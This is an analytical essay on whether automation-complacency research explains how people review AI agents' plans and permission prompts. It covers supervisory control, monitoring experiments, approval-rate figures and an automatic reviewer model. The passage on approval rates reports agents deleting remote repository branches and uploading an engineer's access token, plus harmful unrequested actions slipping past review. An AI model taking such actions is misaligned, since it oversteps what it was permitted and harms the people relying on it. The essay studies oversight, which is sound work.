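# Does automation complacency describe how people review AI agents' plans and actions?

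## What do "supervisory control", "complacency" and "agent approval" mean?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or email. Some of those steps can delete files, spend money or send messages, so many agents ask a person for approval first. The reviewer is the person who approves, refuses, watches or checks what an agent does, and is usually also its user. Automation complacency is an older idea from research on autopilots and industrial process control. It means that people who oversee a reliable automatic system tend to look at it too rarely, and so miss its failures. Many people who use AI agents approve almost everything the agents propose. Whether that is complacency depends on what the reviewer is doing at the time, which changes a good deal within a single session.

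### Four kinds of review

Suppose a programmer wants Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to replace the login system of a small web shop, and starts it in plan mode. In that mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, asks clarifying questions and writes a plan, but does not edit the source code. The plan has six steps, including copying the customer accounts into a new database table and deleting the old table. The programmer reads or skims the plan and accepts it. This is plan approval, a person's acceptance of an agent's proposed series of steps before work starts. Anthropic's *Permission modes* also describes a shortcut that opens the plan in a text editor, where the user can change it before the agent proceeds.

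Then the permission prompts arrive. A permission prompt is a request that a person allow or refuse one action the agent is about to take, such as installing a package or running a database command. In Manual mode, Anthropic explains, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. (Prompts come up during planning as well, because exploring a codebase takes commands too.)

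Between prompts, the programmer can watch the agent's text output, file changes and test results as they appear. The programmer has to be watching to interrupt the agent when it starts editing the wrong file. When the agent reports that it has finished, the programmer can check the work by reading the changed code, running the tests again or logging in as a customer.

"Human oversight" reasonably describes reviewing plans, approving commands, watching runs and checking finished work, but a careless reviewer makes a different mistake in each. A plan describes work that has not happened yet, so the mistake is failing to foresee a problem, such as accepting a plan that deletes the old table before anyone has confirmed that the new one is complete. A permission prompt shows one command, which may look harmless, and the mistake is allowing it without seeing what it will do in context. A person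 watching a run can miss a problem by looking away at the wrong moment. A person checking finished work has all the evidence, but often far too much to review, and the old table may already have been deleted.

Users also decide how much of each kind of review they do. Anthropic presents its modes as different trade-offs between convenience and oversight, and lets users add rules that approve particular tools in advance or block them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the documentation for the data company's agent Cortex Code, warns that its "Bypass Approvals" setting turns off manual approval for every tool call, including file edits, terminal commands and database queries. A programmer who picks that setting answers no prompts and can review the agent's work only by watching and checking. That is much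 closer to the situation of a pilot with the autopilot on than answering prompts is.

### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person directs a machine that does the work. This older concept covers all four kinds of review. The term comes from an analogy with an office, according to *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff translate them into detailed actions and then summarize what happened for the supervisor. A computer can take the staff's place in jobs such as flying an aircraft, running a chemical plant or moving a robot arm under the sea.

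Sheridan and Hennessy give a strict and a broad definition of supervisory control. Under the strict definition, the computer closes a control loop by acting, sensing the result and acting again in response, while the supervisor gives only blanket authorization and occasional adjustments. Under the broad definition, the computer need only turn an operator's commands into detailed actions, or a mass of data into a summary, even without immediate feedback. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and rewrites the function easily meets the strict definition. If a permission prompt precedes every command, the authorization is no longer blanket, but the broad definition still applies.

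Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's job into five functions. Planning is deciding what the computer should control and within what limits. Teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call "instructing", is putting the plan into the machine. Monitoring is watching the automatic operation, which is usually normal, to see whether it is satisfactory, and making small adjustments. Intervening is breaking in to stop a task, start another or take over by hand. Learning is using experience to improve the next plan. The supervisor monitors and adjusts in a tight loop, but feeds lessons back into planning only at long intervals.

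*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) applies this division to the cockpit. A crew that receives a new clearance from air traffic control plans by working out which autopilot mode will carry it out, teaches by entering the targets, and monitors by reading the flight displays. Olson finds typical errors under each function. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to program a glide path of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway. Olson treats this as an error of planning, because the crew did not know which mode was active. At Nagoya in 1994 a crew trying to land struggled against an autopilot that was commanding a climb. They knew something was wrong but could not work out what to do, which Olson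 counts as a failure of intervention. On his account, calling either crew complacent would miss what went wrong.

None of the five functions is approval. The supervisor of the 1980s writes the plan, but a person reviewing an AI agent mostly reads a plan the agent has written. The agent has therefore taken over a large part of planning, while the person can still refuse or change the result. Sheridan and Hennessy imagined something similar. Their ideal system would aid the supervisor "by suggesting possible courses of action" or at least by laying out the likely results of the alternatives. Answering a permission prompt works as either an instruction or an intervention, depending on whether the person says yes or no. Watching a run is monitoring. Checking finished work is harder to classify because it is partly monitoring after the fact and partly learning.

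### Levels of automation, consent and exception

Sheridan's other well-known scheme explicitly includes approval. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer.

| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out |
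| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
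| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether the person should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person |

The difference between levels 5 and 6 matters most for AI agents. At level 5 the machine acts only after a person agrees, which aviation researchers call management by consent. At level 6 it acts unless a person stops it, which they call management by exception. In a small example of management by consent, the A320 will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it.

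The survey *Automation management strategies* found that 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent, in which they are asked first, and most often gave control as their reason. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. Programmers with a deadline and forty routine prompts to answer are in a somewhat similar position, although a survey of preferences cannot show how pilots or programmers actually respond to requests.

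Permission prompts and plan approval are both level 5 arrangements, though approving a plan covers many steps at once. Watching a run is often nearer to level 7, where the person learns what the machine has done, than to level 6. Sheridan and Verplank's wording for level 6 requires that the person hear of the action in plenty of time to stop it, and a shell command may finish before anyone has read the line that reports it. The level also varies within a session. An agent can read files without asking, ask before it edits them, and follow a rule that bars it from some tools regardless of the user's answer.

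Doing nothing also has different consequences under the two arrangements. Under management by exception, an inattentive person lets a bad action through by staying silent, whereas under management by consent, the machine waits and a bad action goes through only if someone approves it. How much this protects depends on how well the person reviews the action. If the reviewer is rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to refusal, the agent does what it would have done at level 7, except that it first waits briefly for a keystroke. The problem predates language models. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots could make informed decisions about actions that a flight computer proposed.

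### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency has a narrower meaning in automation research than in everyday speech, where it is a fault of character, a smug lack of worry. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed decades of studies and settled on a working definition with three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than some standard or optimum requires, and the system's performance observably suffers as a result, typically because the person misses a malfunction or reacts to it late.

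Without the first part of the definition, any careless use of a machine would count as complacency. The second part makes complacency relative to a benchmark, so a person who glances at a very reliable system once an hour may be monitoring it as often as they should. Researchers dispute how to set that benchmark, which affects what a high approval rate can prove. The third part requires a measurable consequence, so researchers can't diagnose complacency from a relaxed manner, or from an accident report that says the crew "should have noticed". The definition grew out of laboratory experiments in which people watched an automatic system while doing other tasks by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when those manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They find it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

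Automation bias is a related concept. It means using an automated recommendation in place of one's own search for and weighing of information, typically when working with a decision aid, such as software that suggests a diagnosis or a route. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. If the login agent quietly breaks the password-reset page while the programmer is reading email, and the programmer ought to have been watching, that may be complacency. If the agent instead recommends deleting the old table, and the programmer agrees because of the recommendation without checking that the copy is complete, that may be automation bias and an error of commission.

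Researchers have not always separated complacency from automation bias so firmly. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) put both under "misuse", by which they meant an overreliance that can result in failures of monitoring or in decision biases. Parasuraman and Manzey went further, arguing that the two are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. This gives some support for extending complacency to agent approval. If the same failure of attention leads people to miss malfunctions and to accept recommendations without examining them, it could well lead them to approve an agent's prompts in the same way. The older studies are a reason to look for this cause in people who review agents, but they don't show that it is there.

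Agent approval therefore fits easily within supervisory control, since the broad definition covers it and level 5 describes it almost word for word. The older research on complacency applies less easily, because Parasuraman and Manzey defined complacency for monitoring, which is one of the supervisor's five functions.

The term "complacency" easily fits a programmer who is supposed to be watching an agent's run and checks it too seldom. It fits much less easily at a permission prompt. The agent has paused to ask a question, so the programmer cannot miss the prompt by looking away, and anyone who answers every prompt is responding as often as possible. They may not read closely enough before answering, but a definition based on how often a person monitors does not measure that. The harm is also hard to observe, since most of the commands that people approve without reading would have been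 fine anyway. Plan approval is even further from the original case, because there is no running process to monitor while the programmer reads the plan. Calling a reviewer complacent at either point would require saying what counts as monitoring there, how much of it the situation required, and what went wrong for lack of it.

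## What did experiments on monitoring automation find?

Most of the evidence for automation complacency comes from laboratory simulations. In a typical one, an automatic system does part of the work and sometimes fails, and the researchers count how many failures people notice. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the experiments that served as a model for later ones, and presented them as the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Before then, the idea rested mainly on reports of accidents and near misses.

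### Three tasks at once

Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions, using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. Two tasks needed constant manual work. People used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target, and they switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks at the right level. An automatic routine handled a third task, which was to monitor the engine gauges and correct any malfunction. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, and the person then had to notice the abnormal reading and respond.

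The researchers varied how often the routine caught malfunctions. According to a NASA report, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002), the routine caught 87.5% of them throughout for some people (14 in every 16) and 56.25% throughout for others (9 in every 16). For the rest, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

People monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second group, starting with ten minutes of high or low reliability made no significant difference.

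People seem to have done badly because the routine's behaviour stayed the same, not because the routine was good. Those whose routine missed almost half of all malfunctions did about as badly as those whose routine missed one in eight. The number of failures doesn't explain the result either. The changing routine caught about 72% of malfunctions on average, so its users met more failures than the group with the good routine and fewer than the group with the poor one, yet they did better than both.

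Prinzel explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person accepts an impression at face value, perhaps because it does not matter at the time, and keeps applying it whenever the same situation recurs. People have no reason to reconsider their impression of a routine that behaves the same way for two hours, but they do if it gets noticeably worse after ten minutes.

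Some people had only the gauges to watch, with no tracking and no fuel to manage. They detected nearly every failure, whether the routine's reliability was constant or not. This is probably the most informative result of the set, because the gauges and the automation were the same. If boredom or blind faith in the machine caused the misses, people with nothing else to do should have missed at least as many. The misses appeared only when other tasks competed for attention. (Whether people with three tasks were looking at the gauges too seldom, or sensibly spending their effort where it was needed, is a separate question, which the psychologist Neville Moray later pressed.)

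### An experiment that did not find the effect

Four years earlier, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration had looked for the same effect and had not found it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, moved along two flight paths. The students had to compare the labels repeatedly to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these pairs, but it failed to announce two of the 24.

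Students with the aid found 35 of the 40 pairs it left out (20 students with two pairs each), and students without it found 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected students with the aid to rely on it and so miss those pairs. The two groups also rated their own effort, attentiveness and boredom similarly.

One possible reason is that Thackray and Touchstone warned the aided group that the computer would miss a few pairs and that catching these was an important part of the job. They thought this might have kept the students motivated. Prinzel reports that Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the result to the short session and the fact that the students had only one monitoring task. The length of the session is not a convincing reason, since Parasuraman and colleagues' own experiment also lasted two hours in total and produced the effect within about 20 minutes. The single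 task is a much better reason, because it matches what happened when people had only the engine gauges to watch. Thackray and Touchstone's experiment was also small, with 20 people in each group and two chances each, so only a large difference in detection would have shown up.

Students without the aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to spot a pair during the first hour and 30.4 seconds during the second. This slowdown is a form of vigilance decrement, a fall in the detection of rare signals as time on watch increases, and it occurred even though these students had no automation to be complacent about. In both groups, all the missed pairs came in the last half-hour. So a missed failure late in a long session is weak evidence of complacency, unless people doing the same work without automation miss fewer.

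Tiredness affected some kinds of detection more than others. Occasionally, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude to signal a broken transponder. The students never missed this, and took no longer to spot it at the end than at the start. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that long monitoring mainly makes people worse at detecting problems that take some thought to see. On this evidence, someone watching a coding agent would still notice a red error message long after they had stopped noticing contradictions between files.

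### Automation that almost never fails

An autopilot might work for months without a fault, so a routine that misses one malfunction in eight doesn't represent it well. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the automation fail only once in a session. People were more likely to miss the failure if they also had manual tasks to do, and if it happened late in the session rather than early.

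*Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 73 people spent 40 minutes supervising three automated search feeds that made two mistakes in total. The participants had no separate manual task, such as holding a joystick steady, though the three feeds competed for their attention. One mistake was a miss, in which the automation overlooked something it should have reported, and 34% of people caught it. The other was a false alarm, which put something on the screen to disagree with, and 67% caught it. The experiment had no unaided group, so it can't show how many of the failures to catch these mistakes were due to the automation. Its results still weaken the claim that people who only monitor will always do well.

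Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, tested whether knowing when automation is less reliable helps people detect a failure. Participants worked in simulated air traffic control with automation that found and resolved conflicts between aircraft, but failed to do so once. The researchers told some participants that the automation would be less reliable at certain times. People caught the failure more often when it happened at a time they expected low reliability than when they expected high reliability. None of them had seen the automation fail before, so the difference came from expectation alone. Automation also reduced workload, but people did no better on the tasks they still did by hand, and they reported feeling less engaged.

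Researchers disagree about what happens after a first failure. Some have described a "first-failure effect", in which people handle the first failure of a previously perfect system badly and later failures much better. Merlo and colleagues reported this pattern in 2000. The obvious explanation is that people learn from the surprise to pay attention.

The experiment by Thackray and Touchstone looks like another example, and Prinzel describes its aided students as slower at the first failure and faster at the second. But the comparison with the unaided students tells a different story:

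| | First unannounced pair | Second unannounced pair |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Students without the aid | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The gap closed because the students without the aid slowed down by almost ten seconds, while the students with it barely improved. Every student found the first pair, so the aid made students slower to find it but didn't make any of them miss it.

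The 1993 results also count against a general first-failure effect. The automation failed repeatedly, and people with a constant routine still missed two-thirds of the failures. If one failure were enough to make people monitor more closely, their detection should have improved quickly.

These findings may differ because people learn only from failures they notice. Sibley and colleagues found that trust fell among people who caught the failures and rose among people who did not, for whom the system still looked perfect. If so, a first failure would improve later performance when it is conspicuous, like a crash or a loud warning, and would do little or nothing when it goes unnoticed. No experiment described here tests this directly, but it matters for agents because their mistakes are often easy to miss.

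### Pilots, controllers and plant operators

Students in a laboratory have little at stake and no professional habits, but evidence from aviation suggests that experts are susceptible too. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) reported a similar loss of detection in qualified general aviation pilots who had an automatic engine-alerting system.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. When it was inaccurate, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. This is close to what Thackray and Touchstone had expected from their students. The controllers were far more expert than the students, but they also had more to do, because they had to manage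 traffic through the sector as well as look for conflicts. The difference in results therefore fits the idea that competing tasks matter more than inexperience. However, the comparison between manual and automated detection rested on a single conflict, so the evidence is limited.

The evidence from outside aviation is less clear. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled earlier experiments and found that as automation takes over more of a task, routine performance improves but performance after a failure gets worse. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for this trade-off among licensed operators in realistic nuclear plant simulations and found little sign of it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the studies were too small to rule out the trade-off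 and had not measured the operators' awareness well. They also pointed out that the operators had reported trouble working with the more automated systems.

A null result from a few crews cannot overturn a large body of laboratory work, but most of that work used novices and failures that came at random. Real operators often know when their equipment is likely to fail, such as in bad weather or just after maintenance, and can watch it more closely then. Experienced users of AI agents may well also learn which jobs their agent tends to get wrong. Laboratory detection rates are probably a poor guide to how often such people would miss a failure, even if the mechanism is the same.

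### Looking and noticing

Metzger and Parasuraman's recordings of the controllers' eye movements partly support the simplest account of complacency, that people stop looking. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than when working by hand. Sibley and colleagues found something similar with their search feeds. People who caught the failures looked longer at the centre feed and returned to it more often, and those who caught the false alarm moved their eyes in a more complex pattern in the two minutes around it.

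Looking away from the display does not fully explain why people miss failures, because moving the display did not solve the problem in two experiments with the flight simulation from 1993. Prinzel reports that Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) put the engine gauges in the centre of the screen, and that people still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability was constant and well when it varied. Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the gauges over the tracking task, so that anyone steering the marker was already looking at them, and people still missed failures.

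So a person can look directly at a failure and not notice it, because their attention is on something else in the same place. This makes complacency harder to measure than it seems from the eye-movement data. Defining complacency by how often a person looks at the automated system works well when they have to turn to another display to see it. When the gauges sit under the joystick marker, the person's eyes are on them constantly, so the number of looks is a poor measure of whether they are paying attention to the gauges.

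Duley's result shows that people can look at something and still be inattentive in the way the classic experiments found, so a reviewer who saw a permission prompt may still have been complacent. The result doesn't show that reviewers are complacent, though, because people in the tracking task were busy with something else when the gauge moved, whereas a permission prompt is about the very thing the reviewer needs to examine.

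### Trust, self-confidence and practice

Questionnaires about trust only weakly predict who will miss failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed a questionnaire on people's "complacency potential", their general readiness to rely on automation, and found that scores were only modestly related to poor monitoring.

Trust has several components, which is part of the difficulty. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and distinguished three components of trust. Performance-based trust is confidence that the system does its job well, process-based trust concerns how it works, and purpose-based trust concerns what its designers meant it to do. People with more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often. The other two components showed no such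 relationship. If this carries over to agents, how often users check an agent's work should depend more on its record on recent tasks than on their opinion of the company that made it.

Even for performance-based trust, a correlation does not show which causes which. Trust may lead people to look less, but people who look less also see fewer failures and so have less reason to lose trust. This seems to have happened to those who missed the errors in the search feeds. The experiment by Bowden and colleagues gives better evidence of cause, because the researchers set people's expectations themselves. Telling people to expect high reliability raised their trust and made them less likely to catch the failure. This still does not prove that trust caused the misses, since the same instructions also told people when it was worth looking.

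Prinzel found that people who were confident in their own ability to monitor were less prone to complacency. But they were also less flexible in using the automation to manage their workload, and they slipped more often into other hazardous states of mind (aviation psychologists' term for things like daydreaming and tunnel vision).

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not remove the effect. This makes sense because each uneventful hour makes the manual tasks easier but also adds to the evidence that the automation needs no attention.

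*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) shows that this sort of learning could be enough to produce complacency. A connectionist model is a computer simulation in which experience strengthens or weakens the links between simple units. This one reproduced the basic complacency effect, the advantage of varying reliability, the influence of task complexity, and the benefit of occasionally handing control back to the person. The model behaved like the human participants without being smug or lazy, which weakens the case for treating complacency as a character flaw, though it doesn't prove that people work in the same way.

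*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators might also stop tracking how well the automation is doing and fall back on what they already believe. The study did not test this, because its participants had only one task, classifying ships with an automated adviser. In the 1993 results, people with three tasks still responded when the automation's reliability kept changing, so busy people do not stop learning about it completely.

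### Conditions that favour complacency, and what they predict for agent review

The evidence is strongest for the effect of competing work. A programmer who starts an agent on the login system and then turns to email, or who runs three agents in three windows, is in much the same position as the participants who had to handle the joystick and the fuel pumps. That programmer should miss more of the agent's mistakes than one who only watches.

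The prediction is less certain for permission prompts, because nothing in the flight simulation stopped and waited for an answer, but it can be tested. If complacency explains careless approval, reviewers with other work waiting should approve many more harmful commands than reviewers with none. If both groups approve about the same number, competition for attention is not the cause, and it would be better to ask whether they understood the commands. Likewise, people who review a plan with nothing else to do should find most of the flaws they are capable of finding.

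The finding about steady reliability suggests that an agent that has done the same sort of chore in the same way for weeks will get little scrutiny, while one that is visibly good at some jobs and bad at others will keep its user alert, even if it makes more mistakes overall. This depends on users noticing the mistakes. In the simulation, a failure showed on the gauges within seconds, but an agent's mistake may surface days later, when a customer cannot reset a password, or may never surface. Users who do not find out about the mistakes will see the agent as steady whatever its true error rate, and will probably come to monitor it less. Taken literally, the 1993 results also imply that a consistently mediocre agent would make people as inattentive as a consistently good one, which seems unlikely outside a laboratory, where users can stop using a tool that fails nearly half the time.

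If only one command in several hundred is harmful, many reviewers will miss it. Those who do will probably trust the agent more afterwards, which should make them more likely to miss the next one. The results on expectation suggest that a reviewer who considers deletion dangerous and configuration edits routine will catch a wrong deletion more often than an equally damaging configuration edit. If omissions are harder to notice than unwanted actions, as the search-feed results hint, a programmer is more likely to notice when an agent deletes the wrong table than when it never makes a backup.

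## Is a high approval rate evidence of complacency?

Users of Claude Code approve almost every permission prompt they see. The share was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). In the August announcement, Anthropic made a second model the default reviewer on individual and team subscriptions and used the approval rate to argue for the change. The company accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users are "clicking through reflexively". When Claude Code presents a plan, however, users reject it 39% of the time.

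Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. Anthropic published these figures in the same announcement:

| Standing permission | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who have written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt (June 2026) | 49.5% |
| Those whose rules allow any shell command | 5% |
| Those whose rules allow any command to an interpreter, such as Python or Node | another 43% |
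| Users who have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start in bypass mode | 25% |

An interpreter runs whatever script it is given, so a rule that allows every Python command also allows a Python script that deletes customer accounts. Anthropic regards these rules as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Some people who wrote them may have thought they were giving a narrow permission, which would be a misunderstanding rather than a lapse of attention. Others knew how much they were allowing and wanted the convenience. Bypass mode is similarly ambiguous, since it is reckless on a company's live servers but fairly sensible on a disposable machine with nothing to damage.

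Standing permissions also affect the approval rate, because they remove prompts that users would otherwise have answered. If users write rules for their routine commands, the remaining prompts should be more unusual, and users should refuse a larger share of them. But refusals fell from 7% to 3% between Anthropic's two accounts. Users may have stopped reading the prompts, but the agent may also have started making fewer bad requests, or new users may have arrived with simpler work.

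### What the rate leaves out

An approval rate can't separate good reviewers from bad ones unless we also know which commands deserved refusal. Suppose that ten of 1,000 commands are harmful and should be refused. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of the commands, and someone who never reads anything approves 100%. Of two reviewers who each approve 97%, one might refuse all ten harmful commands, plus twenty harmless ones because she would rather do the job another way. The other might refuse thirty harmless commands and approve all ten harmful ones.

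There is only indirect evidence of how many requests are dangerous. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one action that Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked. A session can contain hundreds of actions, so the share of actions blocked is probably far below 10%, and some of the blocks will have been false alarms. Dangerous requests do occur. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. But Anthropic assembled only 52 real examples to test its automatic reviewer on.

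The automatic reviewer shows that frequent approval doesn't have to mean poor review. When Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff, it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so its approval rate was above 99%, higher than people's. It still stopped 83% of the 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. The comparison with people is loose, because the tested actions were not the same ones that users see in prompts.

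Anthropic has some evidence that harmful actions get through manual review. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automatic reviewer. Such harm is the observable consequence that Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency requires. However, the sample includes only flagged sessions, and people who keep manual approval on may do different work from people who don't. The figures also omit the dangerous requests that users refused. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence than any usage rate, because the researchers planted the dangerous command and so knew the right answer.

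Rejecting a plan is often a way of asking for a better one, so the 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that the same people can be careful when they want to be. A programmer who sends a plan back twice with comments and then accepts it has rejected two plans out of three, and may never have thought any of them dangerous. If users eventually accepted a plan for every task, a 39% rejection rate would mean about 64 revisions per 100 tasks, which is unremarkable for first drafts. Users have much less reason to ask for changes at a permission prompt, because few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder, and refusing holds up the work.

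The contrast counts against the explanation that users accept whatever the machine proposes, since they clearly reject some plans. It doesn't show whether they reject the right ones.

### The optimal observer

In the laboratory, researchers at least knew which failures people had missed, but Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missed failures alone don't show complacency. Someone with several displays can look at only one at a time, and will miss some signals however well they divide their attention. Suppose a gauge shows each failure for ten seconds, and the other tasks are so demanding that the best schedule allows one look at the gauge every twenty seconds. A person who follows that schedule perfectly will miss about half the failures. Moray and Inagaki would therefore call people complacent only if they look less often than an optimal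 observer would. Moray later called people who look too often "sceptical" and those who look as often as they should "eutactic".

They also disliked the term because calling someone complacent blames that person. They warned that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted in *Complacency*, a review of the term by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance).

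Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing benchmark. They had already repeated the 1993 flight simulation with 24 people and an eye tracker. People with the constantly reliable routine looked at the engine gauges least and detected the fewest failures. (Unlike in 1993, people with a constantly poor routine did clearly better, which suggests that the quality of the routine matters as well as its constancy.)

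To work out what an ideal participant would do, Bagheri and Jamieson let x, y and z be the number of looks per second at the gauges, the tracking task and the fuel tanks. They gave each task a cost, which was 1 if the person never looked at it and 0 if the person never looked away. They estimated the values in between from trials in which people looked at a display in time with a metronome. The ideal participant minimizes the total:

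C(gauges, x) + C(tracking, y) + C(fuel, z), where x + y + z is at most 1.

The optimal strategy was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the tracking task every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. It was almost the same whether the automatic routine was good or poor, because Bagheri and Jamieson measured loss by the percentage of failures missed. The good routine left two failures in every ten minutes and the poor one left seven, but missing all of them counted as the same loss. If the loss had depended on the number of failures missed, the ideal participant would have looked at the good routine less often, and the real participants would have seemed less complacent. Choosing an optimum therefore involves judging which losses count.

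By this benchmark, people with the reliable routine did look at the gauges too rarely. But they began to improve after the first half-hour, and by the eighth ten-minute block they were monitoring about as efficiently as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, because complacency should grow as people spend longer with a reliable machine. That conclusion seems too strong, since Moray and Inagaki's test depends only on whether a person looks less often than is optimal, and in the early blocks these people did. It would be fairer to say that they checked too rarely at first and partly corrected this over time.

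### Is complacency a folk model?

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) raised a more basic objection to complacency than the missing benchmark. They used the concept as their main example of a folk model, roughly an everyday explanation that has passed into science without being tested. They argued that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things researchers can measure. It also can't be falsified, and people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover.

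If the only evidence that users are complacent is that they approve 97% of prompts, it is circular to say that they approve so many because they are complacent. No other approval rate would refute this explanation either, because even at 80%, someone could say that users were still too complacent to refuse more.

People also use the word "complacency" loosely outside computing. Aerossurance reports that when British investigators classified accidents and near misses among railway track workers, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of cases. In one case, a team with no automation to monitor walked back along an open line after lunch because they had done so safely earlier in the day. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the label with two questions, whether people perceived the risk and whether they perceived it but tolerated it.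 These questions are also more useful than the label for permission prompts. A clearer prompt would help a programmer who approves a command without realizing that it deletes the old customer table, but it would make no difference to one who realizes this and approves because there is a backup.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in 2008 by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, which Dekker and his co-authors had attacked on similar grounds. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, separately from how well people perform the task. They also rejected the charge that the ideas can't be falsified. They did not set out to defend complacency, so their reply supports the concept only if researchers can also measure complacency separately from task performance.

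Researchers can sometimes find evidence against complacency, so the idea is falsifiable. Bagheri and Jamieson measured how often people looked, compared that with a benchmark, and reported a result that they thought counted against complacency. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* describes an experiment that used a similar method to study how people accept advice. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles with help from a route-planning agent. The researchers tracked their eyes to work out whether those who wrongly accepted the agent's suggestions had been complacent or had misunderstood the information, which a count of acceptances could not have shown.

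Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is right when complacency is inferred from an approval rate, but much less persuasive when complacency is defined as a measured shortfall in attention. Measuring that shortfall for permission prompts would still require deciding how much attention is enough.

### What careful reading is worth

At a permission prompt, the nearest thing to looking at a gauge is reading the request properly before answering. Reading takes time, and it only pays if it prevents enough harm. If we measure both in hours of work, careful reading is worth it when

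(chance of harm) × (chance of catching it) × (loss) > (reading time).

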